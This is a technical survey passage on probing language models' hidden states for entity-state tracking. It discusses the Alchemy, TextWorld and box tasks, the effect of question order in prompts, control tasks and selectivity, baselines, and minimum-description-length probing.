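If the program receives the word "key" before the story, it can ignore the other objects. It only needs to store which of the seven boxes holds the key, and that takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

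Zou and Tang (2026) prove a general version in *Trace as State*. A processor updates a state s by a fixed rule, s(i) = U(s(i − 1), c(i)), as it reads the items c(1), c(2) and so on. There are m possible states, and a condition z sets the starting one. If z comes first, the processor needs log₂ m bits. If z comes last, in the worst case it has to store where every possible starting state would lead, which takes m log₂ m bits. Zou and Tang call the difference exponential because the two amounts are b and b·2ᵇ bits, where b is log₂ m. In the box example, the ratio is the number of objects.

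Recurrent models come closest to meeting the assumptions because they compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. *Just read twice* (2024) studies them on deciding whether two sets share an element. The memory they need grows with the size of the smaller set, and in the paper's experiments accuracy depends on which set comes first.

The number of bits is hardly the obstacle for a transformer. A GPT hidden state has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, which is more than 600 times what the seven objects require. Even 100 objects with eight possible labels each would need only 300 bits. A transformer also keeps the hidden states of all earlier tokens, so it can wait until the question arrives, then attend to the sentences that mention the key and work out its location. The proof excludes this by assuming a processor that can't reread. Zou and Tang point out that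 a transformer still fits their definition if its stored hidden states count as memory, but with that much memory the lower bound is very easy to meet.

The argument also covers only storage, not computation. A model that sees the word "key" at the start can ignore sentences about other objects, whereas a model without it would have to update the location of every object that moves, within a limited number of layers. Next-word training may do little to encourage this if the model can look up the answer later. Even a vector with ample room for all seven locations might not store them in a form that a linear probe can read. Lack of space is therefore an unlikely explanation when a probe fails to find the global state in a hidden state.

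### Question first or context first

Experiments with prompts avoid the problem of fine-tuning on the task because they keep the weights fixed and change only the order of the input. Left-to-right models usually do worse with the question first, although the recipe results would suggest a small benefit. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) reports average reading comprehension accuracy of 36.44% with the question first and 49.90% with the passage first.

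Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, found a similar difference in multiple-choice reading tests. Across 21 left-to-right models, accuracy averaged 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with the question and options first. The lower score was close to the models' accuracy with no passage. The models could still repeat the options accurately, so forgetting them was not the cause. Bidirectional encoders such as BERT showed practically no difference between the two orders.

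Putting answer options before the passage can lower accuracy because the options' hidden states then contain nothing from the passage. Ok and Lee tested this explanation by copying in the options' hidden states from a run with the passage first, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. The same limit applies to an entity's name. When "key" comes before the story, the story can attend to it, but the hidden state of "key" can't contain the key's location. Putting the name last lets its hidden state include the location, though the story can no longer attend to the name. The fine-tuned GPT could learn to gather what it needed at the answer marker, which may be why the order hardly mattered for the recipes.

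Moving the question from after the text to before it lets the text's tokens attend to the question but stops the question's tokens from attending to the text. To isolate the benefit of an early question, an experiment must therefore keep a copy at the end in both conditions. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) did this with lists of up to 300 random key-value pairs. When the key being looked up appeared only at the end, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell as low as 45.6%, depending on the pair's position in the list. When the key also appeared at the start, accuracy on the 300-pair lists was perfect. For questions about a set of documents, however, repeating the question made little difference.

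Zou and Tang ran the same comparison on a much newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, with very long lists of connections between the nodes of a graph. When the task was to find every node that points to a given one, adding the question at the start raised the share of fully correct answers from 29.2% to 53.0%. When the task was to search outwards from a node, the share rose only from 31.6% to 33.4%. This difference makes sense because a model that already has the target node can judge each connection separately as it reads the list. In an outward search, the connections that matter depend on which nodes the search has already reached, which aren't given in the question. Following a key through a story falls between the two tasks, because the key's location changes but the sentences come in the right order.

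An early question can also change the encoding without improving the answer. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Putting the question before the image shifted the hidden states of the image tokens towards concepts in the question, but four of the five models did worse in that order. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy on one benchmark was 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with it last. Blocking attention from the final token to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last but had no effect when it came first, so the final token had hardly been using the early question directly. Asking the question both before and after the image recovered most of the accuracy lost by putting it first.

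Not every shift in the encoding is due to what the question asks. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to read a word's last letter from the word's own hidden states. Placing a question about the last letter before the word raised the probes' scores in all 16 models, by 0.062 on average. But a follow-up experiment found that changing a neutral opening from "The word" to "In the word" moved the encoding as much as the question did. A probing study that names the entity first would need the same kind of control, such as putting an unrelated object's name first.

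*Represented but misread* (2026) compares language models before and after instruction tuning, and swaps hidden states between the two versions halfway up the layers. Swapping only the text's hidden states did not account for the difference in their answers, even when the question came before the text. The tokens before and after the text also contributed. The answer to a prompt that names the entity first therefore doesn't directly measure the text's own vectors.

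Early conditioning measures what a model can do when given the target, rather than what it encodes without one. With "key" at the front of the box story, a model has to track only the key, and its vectors need not contain the apple's location. Separate runs for the key, the apple and the bell could together recover the global state even if no single run encoded it. Putting the name at the end of a frozen left-to-right model's input comes closer to testing what the model encodes without a target, because the model computes the text's vectors without the name. A correct answer then shows that those vectors contain enough information for the model's own layers to derive the state, though the layers may do so only after the name appears. The probes that Tang and colleagues trained suggest this, because at the last token before the answer they could read the contents of the queried box far better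 than the locations of all the objects.

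## Reading states at the words that mention the entity

Li and colleagues look for an entity's state in the hidden states of the words that mention it, such as "key" in a story about a key. As in post-conditioning, the transformer encodes the text without a target. A rule called the localizer then determines which tokens the probe reads for a given target. The researchers fix this rule in advance, whereas GPT-attn learned which tokens to read from 600 recipes. With T5, the probe is correct for 75.5% of beakers and 96.9% of entities in text-based games. But rules that use no language model come fairly close to both figures, and the probe fails on nearly all the beakers that properly test tracking.

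### Alchemy and TextWorld

The beakers come from Alchemy, a collection of human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in seven beakers. Li and colleagues use 3,657 sequences for training and 245 for testing. They begin each text by stating what each beaker holds at the start, always in the same form, such as "the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 2 red". The starting contents and the instructions determine every later state, so the labels are exact.

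TextWorld is software that generates text-based games, in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up. The training set has 4,000 transcripts from 79 game worlds, and the test set has 500 from nine others. The rooms always have the same layout, but the objects in them change. A player may not have looked everywhere, so a proposition can be true, false or unknown. The game engine records what is true but not what a reader of the transcript could know. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate BART model to predict the facts from the transcript. They labelled a proposition "unknown" when that model's confidence was low, so some of the labels depend on a second language model.

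For most experiments they fine-tuned BART or T5 on these texts, froze the encoder and then trained only the probe.

### The three parts of the probe

The probe evaluates one proposition at a time, such as "the third beaker has 2 green" or "the key is in the chest". It has three parts.

The proposition embedder converts the proposition into a sentence, runs it through the same frozen encoder, and averages the hidden states of its tokens to produce a vector e.

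The localizer averages the hidden states of selected tokens into a vector m. In Alchemy, these are the eight tokens that describe the beaker's starting contents. In TextWorld, they are the tokens in every mention of the entity, or of both entities if the proposition relates two.

The classifier compares e with m, and only this part has weights to train. A beaker has exactly one true description at any time, so in Alchemy the classifier computes

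score = e · (Wm + b)

for every possible description, labels the highest-scoring one true and labels the others false. In TextWorld, it uses the bilinear form, with a separate matrix for each of the three labels:

score(k) = eᵀW(k)m + b(k), where k is true, false or unknown.

Take a text that starts with "the third beaker has 4 green" and later has the instruction "Drain 2 from the third beaker". The probe handles the third beaker as follows:

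1. The encoder computes a hidden state for every token in the text, including the instruction.
2. The localizer averages the hidden states of "the", "third", "be", "aker", "has", "4", "green" and the punctuation mark, which gives m. No token of the instruction goes into the average.
3. The embedder encodes "the third beaker has 2 green", "the third beaker has 4 green" and a sentence for every other possibility. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Baked-in State Probing*, put the number of possible states at 210 per beaker, so a random guess would almost never be right.
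4. The classifier computes u = Wm + b and takes its dot product with each e.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and u comes out as (1, 2).

| Proposition | e | e · u | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third beaker has 4 green | (2, 0) | 2 | false |
| The third beaker has 2 green | (1, 1) | 3 | true |
| The third beaker is empty | (0, 1) | 2 | false |

The probe correctly labels "2 green" true. If u were (2, 1), the scores would be 4, 3 and 1, and the probe would choose the starting contents. The eight words are the same in both cases, so the probe can be right only if the encoder has adjusted the hidden states at "the third beaker has 4 green" to reflect a later instruction.

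The results depend heavily on the embedder. When Li and colleagues instead described each proposition by a list of numbers (the beaker's position and the amount of each colour) and passed it through a small trained network, the BART score dropped from 75.0% of beakers to 45.7%, well below the 62.7% for always predicting "no change". They conclude that the state is linear in the space of sentence vectors but not in these simple features. Part of the explanation is likely that the sentence for an unchanged beaker nearly repeats the words in the text, so the two vectors are similar to begin with.

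### Scores beside the baselines

Li and colleagues report the share of entities (or pairs of entities) for which the probe gets every proposition right, and the share of whole states in which it gets every entity right. All figures below are percentages. Those for models without pretraining come from the best set-up that Li and colleagues tried.

| Model or rule | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
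|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, not fine-tuned | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| BART, not fine-tuned | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuned without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No change from the start | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| No model: most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

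The two measures differ greatly because one mistake makes the whole state wrong. If T5's errors on the seven beakers were independent, all seven would be right 0.755⁷ = 14.0% of the time, close to the reported 14.3%. TextWorld states have many more parts, so small differences per entity produce even larger differences per state. T5 leads the most-frequent-state rule by 15 points on entities and 52 points on whole states.

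Both measures are valid, but each can mislead. The score per beaker looks impressive because most beakers stay unchanged while the instructions deal with others. The score per state makes the simple rules look worse than they are. For example, the "no change" rule gets 0.0% of whole Alchemy states right because nearly every instruction changes at least one beaker, and the rule gets that beaker wrong.

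Pretraining on general text matters more than fine-tuning. A model trained only on the domain texts reached 62.8% on beakers, no better than predicting no change. T5 without fine-tuning scored well above that.

In TextWorld, the probe predicts properties much more accurately than relations. For BART, it gets all the properties in a state right 94.5% of the time and all the relations right 49.6% of the time. It makes errors on 0.04% of propositions about whether something is open, 1.2% about what is inside what, and 11.8% about which room lies north, south, east or west of another. The error rate for directions is odd because the layout is the same in every game. Li and colleagues suggest that the transcripts rarely state these directions, so the model has to infer them from the player's moves.

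### Which words carry the information

To find out where the state is encoded, Li and colleagues varied the localizer. In Alchemy, they trained separate probes on single tokens from the target beaker's description and from its neighbours' descriptions. Probes on the target's own tokens scored best, especially those on the colour word. Probes on tokens from other beakers' descriptions scored barely above 32.4%, which a probe can reach by always predicting "empty". This is far below the 62.7% for predicting the target's starting contents, so a linear probe evidently can't read even those contents from the other beakers' tokens.

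The TextWorld result is quite different. In a comparison that resembles a control task, the probe read one entity's state from the mentions of another, chosen at random. It might have to predict whether the chest is open from the words "old key", for example. T5's score per entity fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%, and its score on whole states from 53.8% to 50.4%. BART's score on whole states stayed at 50.2%.

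There are two possible explanations. Every mention might carry information about the whole game, which a bidirectional encoder makes possible, or the probe might mostly be learning which propositions are usually true. The bilinear classifier can do the latter from almost any hidden state, because e tells it which proposition it is judging. The whole-state scores suggest that the second explanation isn't enough, since the most-frequent-state rule gets only 1.8% of whole states right. Either way, the TextWorld result gives little support for the idea that an entity's state is localized at its own mentions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of locality depends on the data and the model.

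For T5, the probe's accuracy depends more on which mention of an entity it reads than on which entities it reads. It gets 58.6% of whole states right when it reads each entity's last mention, 51.5% when it reads the first, and 53.8% when it reads the average of all mentions. It also doesn't need to read both entities to recover a relation such as "the key is in the chest". T5's score on relations is 55.5% when the probe reads one of the two entities and 54.4% when it reads both, though BART does better with both (49.6% against 41.4%).

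### Why an early mention can reflect later events

The Alchemy probe depends on bidirectional attention. In T5's encoder, the token "green" in the opening description can attend to "Drain" and "2" later in the text, and the layer adds information from those tokens to the hidden state of "green". After several layers, the vector at "4 green" can represent the updated state, 2 green.

A left-to-right model's hidden states never depend on later words, so a probe that reads only the opening description could hardly score much above the 62.7% for predicting no change, even if the model tracks the beakers well elsewhere in the text.

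With a left-to-right model, it helps to read the representation at the entity's last mention, but the entity's state can still change after that. In the box story from the opening section, the key goes from Box 1 to Box 3, and later someone moves "the contents of Box 3" to Box 2. The last mention of "key" comes before that second move, so the representation at any mention of the key can't encode its final location.

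Bidirectional encoding also has a drawback. The hidden states reflect the whole input, so they represent the situation at its end. To probe the state after each instruction, Li and colleagues have to re-encode the text up to that point. A left-to-right model produces hidden states for every point in the story in one run.

### What the probe gets right

Kim and Schuster found that the Alchemy score comes almost entirely from trivial cases, in which the beakers ended up unchanged (62.7% of the total) or were emptied (another 24.9%). The probe was right on only 3.1% of the rest.

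Li and colleagues' error analysis of BART fits this closely. The probe was wrong about 13.3% of the unchanged beakers and 44.6% of the changed ones. When it was wrong, it predicted "empty" in 63.2% of cases and the starting contents in the other 36.8%. The probe seems to have been very close to a readout that only ever predicted one of those two answers, which could score at most 87.6% and would fail on every non-trivial beaker.

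The probe also didn't choose between the two especially well. Of the changed beakers, 67% ended up empty (24.9 out of 37.3), so always predicting "empty" would have been right more often than the probe, which was right for 55.4%. The probe's overall error rate rose with the number of instructions, from 11.3% after one to 33.4% after four.

The probe can predict "empty" at the right beakers only if hidden states in the opening description reflect a later instruction. But the result isn't evidence that the encoder worked out new contents from old contents and an instruction, such as 2 green from 4 green and "drain 2". Kim and Schuster raise a similar objection to an experiment by Li and colleagues that swapped one beaker's hidden states between texts, because the swapped beaker was always empty.

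Several things could explain the 3.1%. Alchemy requires arithmetic and some knowledge of how colours mix, so a model could keep track of the beakers and still get the contents wrong. The linear probe may also be too simple. When Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the same kind of hidden states, it got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. But a decoder that powerful may have worked out part of the answer itself.

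Toshniwal and colleagues gave the fine-tuned BART 100 Alchemy texts and checked which of 100 candidate instructions it rated the most probable continuation of each. Some candidates were impossible in the current state, such as draining an empty beaker. BART's top choice was possible in 48% of cases, compared with about 46% for random picks. Either the model hadn't computed the states or it didn't use them to predict the next instruction.

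BART can learn the task. When Toshniwal and colleagues also trained it to write out the current state, it got 92.2% of beakers and 57.8% of whole states right, and 70% of its chosen instructions were possible. Trivial cases make up 87.6% of the data, so, assuming the same mix of cases here, it got at least 37% of the non-trivial beakers right. Training on next-instruction prediction alone apparently did little to teach the original model to track these states.

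The objection to the TextWorld result is that many facts never vary. For example, the chest drawer is in the bedroom in every game. Kim and Schuster found that always giving the most common answer from the training data, without looking at the transcript, was right 88.5% of the time, which makes T5's 96.9% less remarkable. This rule is stronger than the one in the table above, but it can't easily explain why 53.8% of whole states were right, because a whole state counts as right only if the facts that do vary are right too. So TextWorld is better evidence than Alchemy that the hidden states contain information about the current situation, but not that this information is located at the entity's own mentions.

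### A task without these shortcuts

Besides ruling out guesses from background knowledge, Kim and Schuster set three requirements for their box task. No single word or phrase should give away the answer, so no instruction simply empties a box. Any training examples should share few words with the test. And a model should not be able to succeed by remembering a training example and swapping in new object names, so the starting number of objects in each box always differs between training and test texts.

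The test has 2,200 scenarios with twelve operations each. Each scenario has 91 questions, which cover the contents of all seven boxes at the start and after every operation. An answer counts only if it lists exactly the right objects. The baseline is a fairly strong guessing rule that picks up to three objects from the clauses that mention the box. Most importantly, scores are reported by how many operations affected the box, so results on untouched boxes can't hide failures on the others.

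GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents, so they scored well on boxes whose contents matched the start, especially Flan-T5, and very badly on the others. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the guessing rule on changed boxes, and it still got more than a quarter of them right after seven operations. GPT-3.5 did worse when the instructions depended on context, as in "Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 2", and its accuracy quickly approached that of the guessing rule with more operations.

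Flan-T5 did not show this ability, but Kim and Schuster trained T5 to do the task almost perfectly. After training on sequences of at most two operations, T5 was right more than 45% of the time on longer ones. A T5 trained from random initial weights learned mainly to predict that boxes are empty, so T5's success depended on its pretraining.

The models that succeeded had all been trained on large amounts of program code. GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared open models with versions of the same models that had further training on code. On changed boxes, the code versions did clearly better for DeepSeek and the larger Llama 2 models, but only slightly better for the smallest Llama 2 and for Gemma. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently improve results.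 The best model, an instruction-tuned Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, was right on 64.9% of the boxes with at least one operation.

The same study shows how an average can mislead. The original seven-billion-parameter Llama scored 28.67% overall, but it was right about 97.93% of the untouched boxes and 4.34% of the others.

Tang and colleagues found that the box task also has a shortcut. Every object exists only once, and none returns after an instruction removes it. A model can therefore do well by never listing a removed object, without checking which box it came from. They wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which this shortcut fails, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out.

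| Situation | CodeLlama, 13 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes "the hat" from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and an instruction removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach, and a later one puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

The hat case is a little unfair, because a reader might assume the instruction was meant to say Box 3. The pill case isn't ambiguous in this way, and the larger model still fails on more than a quarter of the texts.

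### Entity tracking in 2026

Results are much more favourable for stories in ordinary prose. Drożdż and Heilbron used short scenes in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between places such as a basket, a drawer and a bag. The 48 human participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They were right 75.3% of the time when writing down the location and 79.3% when choosing between two options. A model counted as choosing correctly if it assigned a higher probability to a continuation in which someone takes the object from the right place than to one in which they take it from a wrong place.

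On that measure, where guessing would give 50%, the Pythia models improved steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. They reached the human level at 410 million. Research with the boxes had suggested a minimum of about 13 billion parameters with a lot of code training, or 7 billion with even more of it.

Several differences between the tasks could explain this gap. In the story test, the model only has to locate one object by choosing between two continuations, which is far easier than producing an exact list of everything in a box, as the box test requires. In the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the last sentence that moves the object always names it and contains the answer, so a model could succeed by finding that sentence, without updating anything. None of these examples has an instruction like "move the contents of Box 3", which moves objects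 without naming them. Their results also can't settle whether training on code is necessary, because both model families that they tested at several sizes had some code in their training data.

Instruction tuning raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 models by up to 52.4 points when they had to write the location, but it didn't help when the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations. On that comparison, the accuracy of the smallest model, with one billion parameters, fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The untuned models could evidently use the object's location to predict text before they could state it in answer to a question, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model's hidden states lack the information.

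The strongest models still fail much harder tests. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts problems by how a variable changes. The variable may keep its first value, take a new stated value, change relative to its current value (x = x + 5), or swap values with another variable. "Move the key to Box 3" is like taking a stated value, because the key's earlier location doesn't matter. Swapping the contents of two boxes requires knowing what both currently hold.

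Four recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well when variables kept their values or were explicitly given new ones. Their accuracy on relative changes and swaps fell to chance once the texts reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Two open models with seven billion parameters were right about 90% of the time when values were stated, but performed at chance on swaps at every length.

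The format of a problem also strongly affects accuracy. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* presents the same sequences in six formats, including program code and spreadsheet cells. On the easiest problems, where no value changes, small models were almost perfect in one format and close to chance when the same variables appeared as named spreadsheet cells.

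## How much a probe can learn by itself

Researchers train a probe on correct answers, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model encoded. If hidden states preserve the text, a flexible enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task that can be done from the text, including following the moves in the box story. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring part of this risk by training the same probe on labels that the model can't have encoded.

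### Control tasks and selectivity

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned a tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "key" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, that tag is the correct answer for every "key" in the training and test texts. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

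The table gives percentages for probes on the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe already memorizes a good deal. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units improves its score on random tags by 21.6 points, but its score on real tags by only 0.1. The larger probe therefore had ample capacity to memorize the real tags, though this doesn't prove that it did.

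Shrinking the hidden layer caused almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Penalizing large weights and training on fewer sentences also worked for some settings, but training on fewer sentences made the probes much worse at the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular restriction at the time but mostly failed. It lowered the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer tagging probe from 4.5 to 4.1.

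On the harder task, a bilinear probe was right 89.0% of the time but had a selectivity of 6.6, and a one-hidden-layer probe was right 92.3% of the time but had a selectivity of −0.7. The bilinear probe's high control score, 82.4%, matters because entity studies often use this kind of probe.

Linear probes can also memorize when they have more input features than examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 784 questions and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe trained on the full states could overfit massively. The study therefore reduces each hidden state to 16 numbers before training.

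Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe is less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get more help from word identity, which is easier to read there because the layer is closer to the input. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reaches 96.3% accuracy, close to the second layer's, but its selectivity is only 20.6. However, the second layer is more selective than the first only because its control score is lower, so the difference isn't direct evidence that it encodes parts of speech better.

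### A control task for the box story

Control tasks suit properties of single words, and Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to apply them to anything broader. The closest copy for the box story would give each object one random box in all stories, so that the key is always in Box 5. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how to calculate what a pure memorizer would score on such a task. It repeats the training label for anything it has seen and otherwise gives the most common label, so

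accuracy = 1 − (share of test questions about unseen objects) × (error rate of the most common label).

With seven equally common boxes, the memorizer scores 100% if it has seen every object. It scores 1 − 0.2 × 6/7 = 82.9% if 20% of the questions are about new objects, and 14.3% if all of them are. On the real task it would score 14.3% in every case, because each story assigns the objects to boxes anew.

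An excellent probe could therefore have negative selectivity. One that located 90% of objects correctly and memorized every object's random box would have a selectivity of −10. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two grammatical properties, because word identity was easier to read from the hidden states than the true labels were. A control that gives each object a fixed label is more informative for recipes, where salt has typical states that a probe can memorize and reuse, and for TextWorld, where the chest drawer is always in the bedroom.

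In the box story, a probe is more likely to rely on the starting box, so a better control assigns a random final box to each pair of object and starting box, or 700 pairs for 100 objects and seven boxes. A probe that does well on this control can recover the object and its starting box, both stated in the opening sentence, and look up the arbitrary answer for that pair. On the real task, the same ability would let it answer with the starting box, which is right for every object that hasn't moved.

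Position is another possible shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success or failure from hidden states at different points in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this second control. A box study could use the same kind of control for the order in which a story introduces its objects.

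Many recent studies use a much weaker control, which shuffles the labels across individual examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), this lowered a three-way probe's accuracy to 0.332, almost exactly chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies models that track a changing state, and swaps whole sequences of states between texts. For one task, the control averages stayed between 0.1747 and 0.1788, close to the 0.1771 scored by guessing from position alone. Even a powerful probe couldn't do well on such labels, because the shuffled training labels contain nothing that carries over to new texts. Shuffling can expose a faulty evaluation, such as one with the same texts in training and test, but it doesn't measure how much a probe can memorize.

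The word "selectivity" now covers both designs. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) calculates it by subtracting the accuracy on shuffled labels from the accuracy on the real labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. High selectivity is far easier to achieve with shuffled labels than with Hewitt and Liang's word-by-word labels.

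### Keeping entities, templates and stories apart

Memorizing raises a probe's test score only if the test repeats something the probe memorized. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes ranked the right answer among their top ten for at least 95% of the training examples. Of these, 426 did so for less than 10% of the test examples.

If the same objects appear in training and test, a probe can learn each one's usual state. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that using different words in training and test, together with a minimal linear probe, makes control tasks unnecessary. This is reasonable as a guard against memorizing words, and a word-by-word control is uninformative after such a split because even a perfect memorizer fails it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, control scores on sequences of words fell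 below zero for this reason, so selectivity came out higher than the real score. Tang and colleagues train a separate probe for each object, so they cannot test on new objects and have to rely on varying each object's location between stories to prevent memorization.

Training and test texts need different templates because a fixed sentence pattern puts the answer in a fixed place. If every move reads "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 3", a probe can learn to copy the last box number. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use differently worded texts for training, validation and test in one of their experiments. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* trains on each of three families of prompts in turn and tests on the other two, for six comparisons in all. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further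 by leaving whole types of scenario out of training.

All the questions about one story should also go in the same set. Kim and Schuster ask 91 questions about each story, and a single operation changes at most two boxes. If the state after step 4 is in the training set and the state after step 5 is in the test set, a probe can recognize the story and repeat most of its answers. The layer should be chosen on a separate validation set, since picking the best of 30 layers by test score favours layers that score well by chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha discard one of their older results because it used the test set this way.

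### What each baseline rules out

The right guessing rate to compare a probe against depends on what the probe could learn without any link between entity and state. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia models lists that pair people or things with tasks, and trained a probe to name the task paired with one of them. A random guess among all 25 possible tasks is right 4% of the time. If a text has six pairs, a probe that detects only which tasks occur in it can reach 16.7% by guessing among those six. At the last layer of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 9.6 times the 4% rate but only 2.3 times the 16.7% rate.

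Probing a model with random weights shows how much a probe can achieve when the hidden states only pass along and mix the input words. If a probe does better on a trained model, the improvement must come from training. But training may only have made the words easier to recover, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model computed entity states.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) shows why probes need to be compared with a text-only classifier, which never sees the model's hidden states. The study trains linear probes on 22 models to predict how strong the evidence is for a medical claim. Their median score is 71.8, on a scale where guessing gives about 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. With shuffled labels, the score is 44.8. But a classifier that counts words and short strings of characters in the claim scores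 78.9, and adding the hidden states does not improve it. The probes' 27-point lead over shuffled labels is therefore not evidence that the models contributed anything beyond the wording.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both always guessing the most common label and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. Probes can pass such tests. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains probes to predict what kind of capability a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right on the targeted feature 79.09% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or sentence embeddings. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes beat text-only classifiers overall at identifying types of reasoning step, but not for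 steps that break a problem into parts, which models tend to introduce with stock phrases.

Word counts would be too weak a baseline for the box story, because "from Box 1 to Box 3" and "from Box 3 to Box 1" contain the same words. A better baseline would be a rule that picks the object's starting box, or one that picks the last box named in a sentence about the object. The starting box matters because Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probes on the box task scored 0.54 to 0.87 on the contents as first stated, but only 0.00 to 0.29 on the updated contents. A text classifier strong enough to follow every move would score 100%, and no probe could beat it, so the baseline should be about as powerful as the probe.

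| Comparison or split | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label, overall and for each entity | Success from uneven labels or typical states | Use of wording |
| Guess among answers present in the text | Detecting which answers occur, without linking them to entities | Copying a stated answer |
| Starting state | Success on entities that never change | Other rules of thumb, such as the last box named |
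| Text-only classifier of similar power | Success from wording that needs no model | Whether the model computed the state or made the text easier to use |
| Same model with random weights | Success from architecture and passed-along words | What exactly training added |
| Control task with reusable labels | High scores from a probe with little room to memorize | A general rule learned by the probe |
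| New entities in the test | Memorized facts about entities | Fixed sentence patterns |
| New templates in the test | Reading the answer from a fixed place | Rules that hold in any wording |
| Whole stories in one set | Recognizing a story and repeating its answers | Similar stories in both sets |

### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe performs, but not how hard the task was to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both. In its setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so good predictions make the message shorter. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message must also give him what he needs to decode the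 labels.

The simpler of their two methods sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on these labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block's labels | hidden states, probe trained on earlier blocks).

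A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 questions about the location of objects, with eight possible labels. In one case the hidden states clearly record the locations, and in the other the labels are arbitrary and the probe has to memorize them.

| Block | Probe trained on | Bits per label, clear record | Bits per label, arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | nothing | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Next 300 | 100 labels | 1.0 | 2.5 |
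| Last 600 | 400 labels | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Total bits | | 660 | 1,950 |

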